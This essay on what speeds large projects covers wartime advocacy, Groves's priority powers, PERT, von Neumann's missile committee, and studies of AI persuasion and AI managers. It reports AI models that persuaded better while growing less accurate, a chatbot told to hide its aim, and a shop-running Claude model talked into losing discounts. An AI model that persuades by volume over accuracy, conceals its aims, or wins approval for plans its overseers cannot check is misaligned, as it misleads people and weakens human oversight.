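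Wilkins's calculation was probably the easiest part to replace, since engineers in Germany and the United States were already experimenting with detection by radio. It is harder to say who would have promoted radar in Britain without Watson-Watt. Tizard's committee was looking for such a proposal, so somebody else may well have made one within a year.

The main obstacle for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British centre for reading enemy messages, was reaching someone with the authority to give them more staff. On 21 October 1941 Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to Winston Churchill because their requests through the usual channels had failed. One section had stopped working at night for lack of people, which delayed the daily recovery of German naval cipher settings by at least twelve hours. About twenty untrained clerks would have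 been enough to restart the night shift.

Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself. Churchill ordered his staff to give the codebreakers what they wanted "on extreme priority", and within a month the head of the secret service reported that this was being done. The four men had already made much the same argument to lower officials, and hardly anyone outside Bletchley knew their names. But Churchill had visited Bletchley that September, valued its work, and could overrule the officials who had refused.

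Without the letter, the clerks might have arrived weeks or months later, and every day until then the naval messages would have been half a day older when read. This differs from the time saved on an invention. The codebreakers' intelligence made their work valuable enough for Churchill to care about, but bypassing their superiors to ask for twenty clerks took some nerve and no special intelligence.

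### Two eminent advocates who failed

Churchill was much less receptive to Niels Bohr, one of the most famous physicists in the world. In 1944 Bohr argued that the Western allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. Roosevelt's support can't have been very firm, because that September he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union and to have Bohr's activities investigated.

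Bohr was able and famous and met each leader in person, but he still failed. The codebreakers had asked Churchill for something small that served a goal he already had, whereas Bohr wanted him to give up a policy. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, Bohr's proposal had little downside, because Soviet spies had already obtained many of the secrets. Churchill did not know about the spying, and he could not have learned of it from a better argument.

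Szilard is an even better comparison because he succeeded in 1939 and failed in 1945 with some of the same methods. By then his aim had changed. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, recounts that from 1943 many of the project's scientists feared a German bomb less and began to worry about the world after the war. In March 1945 Einstein signed another letter to help Szilard reach Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in April before Szilard could meet him. The new president's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

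On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the full terms of surrender and given a chance to accept them. Truman never saw it. Ord says it went through Byrnes, while other accounts say Groves's office held it back; both men wanted it to fail. The petition also encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

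The arrangements of 1941 had made such an outcome likely, because the advocates won their money but the scientists lost much of their access in the process. When Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon, Roosevelt decided that American scientists should not, and gave control of policy to a small group. Bush then instructed the scientists to leave policy alone. Ord cites Bush's diaries as evidence that Bush wanted to silence Lawrence and Compton in particular.

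### The same manuscript under two names

In these historical cases the argument, the speaker and the listener often changed together. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) kept the argument fixed and varied the named author. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote a paper together. As the researchers explain in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, they submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* and invited specialists to assess it. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some no author. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*, Smith had more than 54,000 citations at the time, Inoua had 42, and 821 people agreed to review the paper.

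Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no author's name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. Smith's status also made people more likely to agree to review the paper.

If a journal accepts a paper only when neither of two reviewers recommends rejection, the reviewers decide independently, and each attempt takes four months, Smith's version would be accepted 59 per cent of the time (0.77 × 0.77) and Inoua's 12 per cent. Smith would then wait about 7 months on average and Inoua about 33. This rough calculation overstates the gap, because authors improve their papers between attempts and reviewers of the same paper tend to agree. But an equally good argument could easily take a year longer to be accepted under an unknown name.

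It can be reasonable to take account of a name. A Nobel laureate's papers are probably better than average, and a reviewer can't check everything. Roosevelt could check almost nothing about uranium, so it was reasonable for him to consider who had signed the letter. The experiment used only one paper, with reviewers for a finance journal, so its result may not apply to heads of government. If anything, status probably matters more to people who can't judge the content themselves.

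### Does a more capable advocate persuade more people?

Experiments with AI can vary an advocate's ability, which historians can't do. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about political issues, and measured their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive.

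Other changes had larger effects. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale but with different post-training (further training after the main training), differed by 3.5 points. On the study's fitted line, a model would need about 160 times as much computing to gain that much. Post-training aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised it by 27 per cent compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. One small model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger model, when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies.

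Model size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and its effect on persuasiveness was not clearly different from zero among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Still, persuasion seems to depend less on general ability than on specific training and instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled persuaders who could win large cash prizes. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on British policy issues, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

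| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research; chose the issues | 8.3 |
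| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool that showed what AI would have written | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructed to give facts and evidence | About 12.9 |

In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

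The AI's advantage came mainly from speed rather than better thinking. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters in the same study disappeared, though it still matched world champions, which is impressive. Under these limits, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

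When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An advocate for a long project has to win commitments that outlast the listener's enthusiasm, such as a budget, a priority rating or the appointment of somebody like Groves.

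### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

In most experiments, people don't discount a message when they know that a machine wrote it, which is surprising if status matters as much as the finance reviewers' verdicts suggest. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans the same AI-written policy messages. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the messages, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) similarly found no significant difference between chatbots that claimed to be human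 and chatbots that said they were AI, either immediately or after five weeks.

Some earlier results conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. The conflict may come partly from what researchers measured, since people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it.

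Knowing a speaker's purpose affects persuasion more than knowing the speaker is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone had realised it was an AI anyway. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

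### Getting a hearing

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into two steps, reaching people and then changing their minds. The AI results above concern only the second step, because the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, they typically talked for 14 minutes. Reaching a political leader can be difficult. Sachs waited about two months for his appointment with Roosevelt, and Szilard's petition never reached Truman. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that being highly persuasive does not give an AI unlimited reach.

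Ability can also help with the first step. Szilard had little influence in 1939, but he worked out whose name would impress Roosevelt and found somebody who could deliver the letter. A more intelligent advocate might find such routes sooner and tailor the case to each official. The advocate would still depend on other people's status and goodwill, and Szilard lost his best route when Roosevelt died in 1945.

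AI may also make it harder to get a hearing. If anyone can produce a polished, well-argued proposal in minutes, officials will receive far more of them and have to choose which to read. They may then rely even more on the sender's name or a colleague's recommendation. This would be less of a problem for proposals that someone can test cheaply, as Watson-Watt and Wilkins did at Daventry.

Officials are easier to reach when they have asked for advice, as the US Air Force did when it set up John von Neumann's missile committee in the 1950s. But they generally know what an advocate wants from them, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment that knowledge halved the chatbot's effect. They also have to find the money, and persuading a government to spend $1.8 billion on a weapon that nobody has built is a much bigger task than shifting an opinion by 13 points or a donation by 21 pence.

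## Project management: authority and skill in directing the work

Once a government has committed the money, somebody has to decide what to buy, whom to hire and which problem to attack first. Some managers who are praised for their skill get results quickly because they have the authority to commit money and people and set priorities without asking anyone. A mediocre manager with plenty of authority may finish before a brilliant one who has to argue for each purchase. Feynman's reorganisation of the Los Alamos computing group required Oppenheimer's authority as well as skill.

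### The powers Groves obtained

Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project on 17 September 1942. A history from Y-12, the uranium plant the project built in Tennessee, describes his next two days. On the 18th he sent his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, to buy 1,200 tons of uranium ore that a Belgian mining company had already shipped to the United States. On the 19th he asked Donald Nelson for the right to use the highest priority rating, AAA. Nelson headed the War Production Board, which decided whose orders American factories had to fill first. When Nelson resisted, Groves wrote a letter granting the rating for Nelson to sign and threatened to go to Roosevelt. OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, adds that Groves also acted within two days to obtain the Tennessee site.

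The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, records in its official history that from 26 September 1942 Groves and his district engineer could put an AAA rating on any single order that they could not otherwise get in time. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each such rating, but secrecy ruled that out, so the project's own liaison officer in Washington approved them and reported each one within a day. No other agency had been given this power. The project as a whole had been rated AA-3 since July 1942, the same as other war construction, which helped to hide its importance. It did not reach AA-1 until July 1944, though popular accounts often give the impression that it was all rated AAA from September 1942.

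Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 per cent of the company's orders already carried an AA-1 rating. With an AA-3 rating the equipment would have waited behind those orders, but an AAA rating put it at the front. By March 1946 the project had used AAA ratings on orders worth $77 million. This was about 4 per cent of the $1.8 billion it spent in its last three years, but these were the orders most likely to delay the rest of the work.

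Groves also had what the Nuclear Museum calls "a virtual blank check" and quickly began recruiting companies such as DuPont, Union Carbide and General Electric. They brought engineers and managers who were used to building large plants. In Giffard's account, established engine firms played a similar role in developing the jet.

It is hard to say how much of this was Groves's own doing. In June 1942 Roosevelt had approved a report recommending the highest priority for the most promising plants once their designs were far enough advanced. Both Groves and Colonel James Marshall, who ran the district before him, could cite that approval, but Marshall obtained only AA-3. The comparison favours Groves, though the designs were also further along by September. If Marshall had stayed in charge, the General Electric order would have exposed the problem by early 1943. James Conant would probably have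 taken it up, since in the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he called the AAA rating one of the project's turning points. If that guess is right, Groves's visit to Nelson saved at most four or five months, and only on orders that needed AAA before then.

The project did some of its best purchasing without relying on ratings. In early 1944 Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools, and manufacturers quoted four to six months. Groves's Washington office could have asked the board to divert tools from other war programmes, but that would have done those programmes some harm. Instead its staff found out that the government was cancelling aircraft contracts at a Brewster factory on Long Island. They stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools, had Army trucks waiting, and got all seventy. When the magnets for one uranium plant needed more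 copper than the country could spare from making shells, the office borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

These solutions were clever, but the Treasury would probably not have lent the silver to an ordinary factory manager. The Manhattan District's history claims that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. That claim may be exaggerated, since the district was describing its own work, but the General Electric order shows how a priority rating could save time.

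### Polaris and its famous planning method

Polaris, the US Navy's first ballistic missile for submarines, has a reputation for skilful planning. The Navy's Special Projects Office ran the programme in the late 1950s and developed a scheduling method for it, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners draw the project as a network that shows which tasks must finish before others can begin. For each task, engineers estimate an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and the planners combine them:

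expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6.

A task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks therefore has an expected time of 7 weeks. Adding up the expected times along each chain of tasks shows which chain is the critical path, and so where extra money or people would speed up the project.

PERT tends to underestimate delays when several chains of tasks have to finish before the next step. Suppose a test needs two components, each equally likely to take 8 months or 12. Each takes 10 on average, so PERT predicts that the test can start after 10 months. But it can start after 8 only if both components take 8, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it starts after 12, so the true average is 11. With ten such components it would be almost 12. PERT's estimates for individual tasks are also hard to trust. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, complained that after more than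 fifty years no scheduling system was both simple to use and based on properly tested distributions of task times.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky doubted that PERT had much to do with building the missile. His book *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) explains that PERT served to protect the programme from outside interference. The office cultivated a belief in its managerial brilliance, and officials who might have demanded audits or changes left it alone. Laufer (2014) quotes Sapolsky as writing that it did not matter whether the parts of the management system "functioned or even existed", so long as the right people believed in them for a while. Laufer also quotes Andrew Davies and Michael Hobday, who wrote that the Navy did not use PERT to build Polaris, and credited leadership, good management and shared commitment.

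In *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, Chao (2026) takes the traditional view that PERT sped up the schedule. Sapolsky's account deserves more weight because his book is a detailed study of the programme, while hers is a student paper. A better reply to Sapolsky might be that drawing the network makes engineers write down how tasks depend on each other, which could help even if the dates are wrong.

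PERT may have saved time even if Sapolsky is right. If a programme's money is held up for three months while it answers auditors, and its engineers can't work without that money, it finishes three months later. By using PERT to keep auditors away, the office protected its funds and priority, which could have saved time even if nobody used PERT to schedule tasks. This took political skill, which the office used to defend authority it already had.

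This also suggests why other organisations may have gained little from PERT. They could copy the charts but not the Navy's circumstances, which included a need for political cover and an audience that had never seen such charts. Sapolsky thought the method spread quickly because managers were unsure how to manage and so adopted techniques that were nearly useless.

### Did authority cause success?

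The bomb and Polaris both succeeded, and historians have written much less about managers who had as much authority and failed. Project SAPPHO, at the University of Sussex, compared successes with failures. *SAPPHO Updated* (Rothwell, Freeman and colleagues, 1974) covered 43 pairs of innovations, 22 in chemicals and 21 in scientific instruments. Each pair was a commercial success and a commercial failure aimed at the same market, so a product that worked well could count as a failure if it didn't sell.

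In SAPPHO, the person responsible for the successful innovation was usually more senior and had greater authority than the person responsible for the failure. The successful firms also understood their customers better, paid more attention to marketing and made more use of outside scientific advice. They did their development work more efficiently, but not necessarily faster. SAPPHO is therefore much better evidence about whether a project succeeds than about how much time a good manager saves.

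Even for project success, the finding doesn't show that authority made the difference, because firms may give senior managers the projects that already look promising. Suppose there are 100 promising projects, of which 60 per cent succeed, and 100 unpromising ones, of which 20 per cent succeed, whoever is in charge. If senior managers get 70 of the promising projects and 30 of the others, they will have 48 successes. Junior managers, with the rest, will have 32. The senior managers' success rate would be one and a half times the junior managers', even though seniority had no effect.

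Comparing products aimed at the same market reduces this problem, since both firms faced similar demand, but one design may still have looked better than the other at the start. The Sussex researchers also collected their evidence after the products had succeeded or failed, when people's memories of who had been in charge may have changed to fit the result.

The Manhattan Project shows that a project's promise can win its manager authority, and that this authority can also speed up the work. Groves received his powers because the British report and the American reviews had already made the bomb look feasible. But the General Electric order moved up the queue because of its rating, regardless of how promising the bomb was. Authority probably caused some of the success that SAPPHO found, but only an experiment that gave managers authority at random could show how much.

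### Managers with equal authority

Experiments can give every manager the same authority and measure what skill adds. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, brought 555 people, most of them students, to a laboratory at the University of Essex and put them in teams of one manager and two workers. Each manager led four randomly formed teams.

The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and each team's overall score was the lowest of its scores on the three types. Only progress on the lowest-scoring type could raise the overall score, just as only faster work on the critical path can shorten a project. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the overall score, but not which type was holding it down. Each worker could see only the score for the type they were working on. A manager who forgot to ask workers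 for their scores could leave everyone working on problems that no longer affected the result.

A good manager might simply have been good at the puzzles, or lucky in getting able workers. The researchers therefore tested everyone alone beforehand and used the results to predict how each team should do:

manager's contribution = average over the four teams of (actual score − predicted score).

A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. Such a team would beat an otherwise equal team with an average manager roughly 56 per cent of the time. Differences between managers affected team scores about as much as differences in the workers' combined ability.

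Good managers checked on progress, kept people motivated and matched them to suitable problems. The best predictors of a manager's contribution were fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and scores on a test of economic decision-making, in which people have to allocate resources well while keeping track of many numbers. Age, sex, education and personality predicted little.

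In half the sessions, the people who most wanted to be manager got the job, and their teams did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen at random. That is about the same as the effect of having a manager with fluid intelligence one standard deviation lower. People who wanted to be in charge tended to overrate their social skills.

Eight minutes of puzzles are very different from running a missile programme, so the researchers also studied managers who moved between the shops of a South American grocery chain. A manager one standard deviation better raised a shop's annual sales by about 25 per cent, or $4.1 million, and the decision-making test was again the best predictor. The chain did not move managers at random, so this estimate is less reliable than the laboratory one.

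If a better manager raised a project's rate of progress by 25 per cent, a 30-month project would take 24 months. But a grocery is a standard operation with known suppliers, whereas an invention often has to wait for something no manager can order. A clearly better manager might save those six months if nearly all the work on the critical path responds to management.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

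Other research on leaders finds a modest benefit from intelligence. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after adjusting for leaders varying less in intelligence than the general population. At 0.27, intelligence accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership. The correlation was higher when researchers used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence instead of a written test, perhaps because people assume that successful leaders must be clever.

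Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found that ratings of how managers led rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, with the decline statistically clear by 128. A simple correlation would miss this pattern because it treats each extra point of intelligence as helping as much as the last. The ratings came from the subordinates, colleagues and superiors of 379 middle managers, and intelligence scores were available for 171 of the managers.

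Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader may challenge the leader's judgement. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and Φ(*x*) the share of the group that falls below *x*. The share who can follow, minus the share who may challenge, is then

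[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

For a bell-shaped distribution, this is greatest when *z* = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations (18 IQ points). At that point, 31 per cent of the group can follow the leader and 12 per cent may object. If the leader is two standard deviations above the group, hardly anyone is in a position to object, but only 14 per cent can follow. Antonakis and colleagues put the average IQ of the managers' subordinates at about 106 and so expected a peak at 124, within the margin of error of the peak they found.

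The peak is in how leaders appear to the people around them. Antonakis and colleagues emphasise this, and even their measure of a leader's effectiveness was a rating. They mention earlier research which found that the more brilliant American presidents performed better overall but entered office with the narrowest majorities. Weidmann and colleagues measured what teams produced and found that intelligence helped, although they did not report a test for a peak. Perceptions still affect performance somewhat, because a manager whose staff don't understand the plan will struggle to get them to carry it out.

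There is little reason to expect a non-human manager's influence to peak at the same level of intelligence. In Simonton's theory, influence declines past the peak because followers don't understand the leader. If a leader could simplify the message for everybody and still have it accepted, influence would keep rising with intelligence, though more and more slowly. Simonton thought people couldn't do this, because a simplified speech sounds condescending to some listeners and naive to others. But an AI system can explain the same decision to each member of a team separately, in as much detail as that person wants. The level of intelligence at which influence peaks also rises with the group's average intelligence, so a manager of other AI systems would have a different peak, if it had one at all.

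An AI manager's human superiors would have a problem that is harder to solve, since a simple explanation can persuade them to accept a plan without enabling them to check it. They may reasonably refuse to approve $5 million of equipment based only on such an explanation.

### AI systems as managers

Humans led the teams in the most careful experiment so far that combines AI with team leadership, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). Each of 249 people led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents. Each team had to solve problems such as why a machine had broken down, using clues divided among its members. The leader had to draw out the clues and decide on an answer.

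People who led humans well also led AI well, with a correlation of 0.67 between their scores with human and AI teams, or 0.81 after correcting for the noise in each. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for those one standard deviation below. The better leaders asked more questions and let the conversation pass back and forth, but they didn't talk more. Expressing positive emotion was associated with better results from human teams but not from AI ones.

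So skill at managing people seems to carry over to managing AI agents, at least in short conversations about a puzzle. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI system would make a good leader, but the same test with an AI as the leader could. Managers in the Essex task often got absorbed in their own problems and forgot to check on everyone else's. An AI system should have an advantage in a task like that if it could follow all three scores at once.

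Actual attempts to put AI in charge of something have been more modest. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, did the physical work. The business lost about a fifth of its $1,000. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15, and let staff talk it into discounts it had the authority to refuse.

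Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper. The shop became mostly profitable, but Anthropic doubted that this was because of the chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before it promised anything, seems to have helped more. The supervisor and shopkeeper were built on similar models and were too obliging in the same way. Current models are considerably more capable than those of 2025, but the episode is still a reason not to assume that a second AI will catch the first one's mistakes.

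In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This covers work at a level Anthropic calls AL4, in which Claude leads under human supervision. Leading research in this sense is different from deciding how much money or how many people it gets, which is most of what Groves did.

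Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which may overstate Claude's role. But if the rating models have not changed since February and the work has not become harder to classify, most of the rise is probably real, because a large bias of this kind would have pushed the February figure above 1 per cent too. An outside team could check this by rating a sample of the same projects.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure leaves out tasks that failed, whether because nobody intervened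 or despite intervention.

An intervention may take a researcher only a minute, but the agent can lose much more time waiting for it. If an agent pauses a six-hour task at seven in the evening to wait for an answer, and the answer comes at nine the next morning, the task takes twenty hours. An AI manager could reply at once if it knew the answer and the company allowed it to decide.

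## John von Neumann's career divided by type of contribution

People often cite the mathematician John von Neumann as proof of what intelligence can do. He grew up in Budapest, published his first paper at 18 and became a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton at 29. By his death in 1957 he had done major work in set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory and computing, and had sat on many of the committees that advised the American government on weapons. His career includes every type of contribution except persistence against official neglect, which he seldom faced.

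### Shock waves and the stored program

In 1942 von Neumann worked out how the chemical reaction behind a shock wave, a front at which pressure jumps almost instantly, keeps a detonation going. Yakov Zeldovich had published much the same theory in the Soviet Union in 1940, and Werner Döring reached it in Germany in 1943. If another able physicist would have needed until 1943, as Döring did, von Neumann gave American researchers the theory about a year early.

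Von Neumann's work on implosion at Los Alamos combined insight into shock waves with calculation. It also involved advocacy, since the laboratory took the method more seriously after he visited in the autumn of 1943, although Seth Neddermeyer had proposed it months earlier.

His most famous insight, the stored-program computer, is harder to credit to him. Such a computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so people can give it a new task without rewiring it. Von Neumann described one, the EDVAC, in a draft report in June 1945. Engineers still call the general layout the "von Neumann architecture".

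J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the construction of ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania, were already planning the EDVAC when von Neumann joined their discussions in late summer 1944. They said they had thought of storing the program before he arrived, and Eckert had written a memo early that year about a machine that would keep some instructions on magnetic discs or drums. Herman Goldstine, the Army's officer on the project, circulated the 1945 draft with only von Neumann's name on it. Lawyers later decided that this counted as publication, which prevented Eckert and Mauchly from patenting the ideas.

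Von Neumann's supporters credit him with the logical design. He described what the memory, control and arithmetic units had to do without tying them to particular electronic parts, which made the plan much easier for outsiders to use. That was a real contribution, but he probably saved little or no time on the idea of the stored program itself, because Eckert and Mauchly had it or were very close to it.

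The report may have saved more time by spreading the idea. Maurice Wilkes, who built one of the first stored-program computers at Cambridge, read it in May 1946 and attended lectures on the subject in Pennsylvania that August, so the report gave him the idea about three months early. Others had the report up to a year before the lectures. A year is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the time saved, unless the lectures would have been much worse without the report.

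### A fast mind and faster machines

Von Neumann's mental speed is the subject of many stories. In one, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The easy way to find how far the fly travels is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The hard way is to add up its trips. The first is 12 miles, and each later trip is a fifth as long as the one before:

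12 + 12/5 + 12/25 + … = 12 / (1 − 1/5) = 15.

Von Neumann supposedly answered at once. When the questioner said he must have known the trick, von Neumann replied that he had simply summed the series. The story may have been embellished, but it shows that a fast calculator gains little over an ordinary person who sees the short cut.

Von Neumann also did much to make fast human calculation unnecessary, for example by arranging for Los Alamos to run its first hydrogen bomb calculation on ENIAC. People still had to choose the problems and put them into a form the machine could handle.

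### The computer at Princeton

In 1946 von Neumann started a project to build a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study. The project first required advocacy, because many of the Institute's scholars did not want engineers there and he needed money from the armed services. He then hired Julian Bigelow as chief engineer and left most of the construction to him.

Von Neumann's management of the Princeton computer project had mixed results. The machine began working in 1951, after Manchester University had run a small stored-program computer in 1948 and Wilkes's machine at Cambridge had followed in 1949. The Princeton team was attempting a faster design than either, and much of the delay came from the memory. The electronics company RCA could not supply the memory tubes it had promised, so the team switched to a type invented in Manchester. A more forceful manager might have switched sooner,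 but the project would still have had to wait until someone invented a usable memory.

Von Neumann's decision to share the plans for his Princeton computer probably mattered more than when it started running. Several laboratories built versions of it while work at Princeton continued. One of these, the MANIAC at Los Alamos, was running in 1952. Groups that copied the design avoided some of the work of inventing their own, though nobody knows how many months each saved.

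### Gardner chooses a chairman

Von Neumann's most influential advocacy concerned the intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that carries a warhead above the atmosphere to a target thousands of miles away. Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, recounts that when General John Sessums asked a panel of Air Force scientific advisers for a stronger missile programme in 1950, they "laughed [him] out of the room". The advisers expected the warhead to burn up on its way down. That December the research organisation RAND reported that long-range missiles had become feasible. According to the official history by Neufeld (1990), some officers dismissed this as "highly theoretical". The Air Force began the Atlas missile project in 1951 but pursued it slowly.

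In 1952 the engineer H. Julian Allen found that a missile with a blunt nose would push much of the heat of re-entry into the surrounding air. That November the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which at 82 tons was far too heavy for a missile. But in March 1953 von Neumann and Edward Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that a hydrogen bomb weighing less than a ton would be possible by 1960. A smaller rocket could carry such a warhead, and the warhead would be so powerful that the rocket would not have to be very accurate.

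Bernard Schriever, then a colonel, heard them speak. *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes how he went to Princeton in May to check the forecast with von Neumann. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's special assistant for research and development, made the same trip twelve days later. Gardner was 37, impatient and already publicly in favour of a faster missile programme. He and Schriever then sought confirmation from the Scientific Advisory Board, whose nuclear weapons panel supported the forecast in October. Von Neumann chaired that panel, so part of the confirmation came from the man they had already consulted.

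Gardner still had to win over the Air Staff, the officers at Air Force headquarters. As late as June 1953, its director of research and development had asked for a budget that funded Atlas at a slower pace. The Air Staff wanted its own Scientific Advisory Board to run any review. Gardner instead got permission for an independent, eleven-member Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, soon known by its code name, the Teapot Committee. Von Neumann became its chairman.

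Gardner chose von Neumann partly because of the forecast. He later recalled picking the other members in the hope that they could influence officers and officials who doubted the missile. The historian Neil Sheehan, whom Gainor quotes, thought Gardner essentially wanted eminent scientists to confirm that the missile was feasible.

### The report of February 1954

The committee first met on 9 November 1953 and divided into three groups, one for each of the Air Force's long-range missiles. Von Neumann's group took Atlas. The other two, Snark and Navaho, had wings and flew more like aircraft. Lawrence Hyland, who led the Navaho group, remembered that von Neumann summed up in a "masterly fashion" and persuaded the others that Atlas was the most promising.

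Von Neumann did not persuade the other members of everything. He was convinced that the Soviet Union was a grave danger, and the first draft contained strong language about Soviet missiles. The other members thought there was too little evidence for this and insisted on a weaker statement that a Soviet lead could not be ruled out. Von Neumann had to put his "grave concern" in a personal note.

The committee reported on 10 February 1954. It recommended a lighter warhead and a much looser accuracy requirement, and it called for a new organisation to manage Atlas because it doubted that the contractor, Convair, could do so. Accounts differ on how soon it expected a usable missile. Gainor gives six to eight years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives five to six.

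On 11 March, Gardner submitted a plan to spend $1.5 billion over five years. Eight days later Harold Talbott, the Air Force secretary, ordered the service to go ahead, and on 14 May the Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority. Schriever, now a general, took command of the programme on 2 August in a former schoolhouse near Los Angeles.

By then the committee had become a permanent advisory group. At its July meeting, members worried that Schriever lacked enough authority over requirements and contracts. On 29 July his superior, General Thomas Power, gave him "complete control and authority over all aspects of the program". The committee's continued advocacy therefore helped Schriever manage the project. Neufeld records that 42 separate authorities could still review his plans until the Pentagon cut the number to ten in November 1955.

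### The same conclusion from RAND

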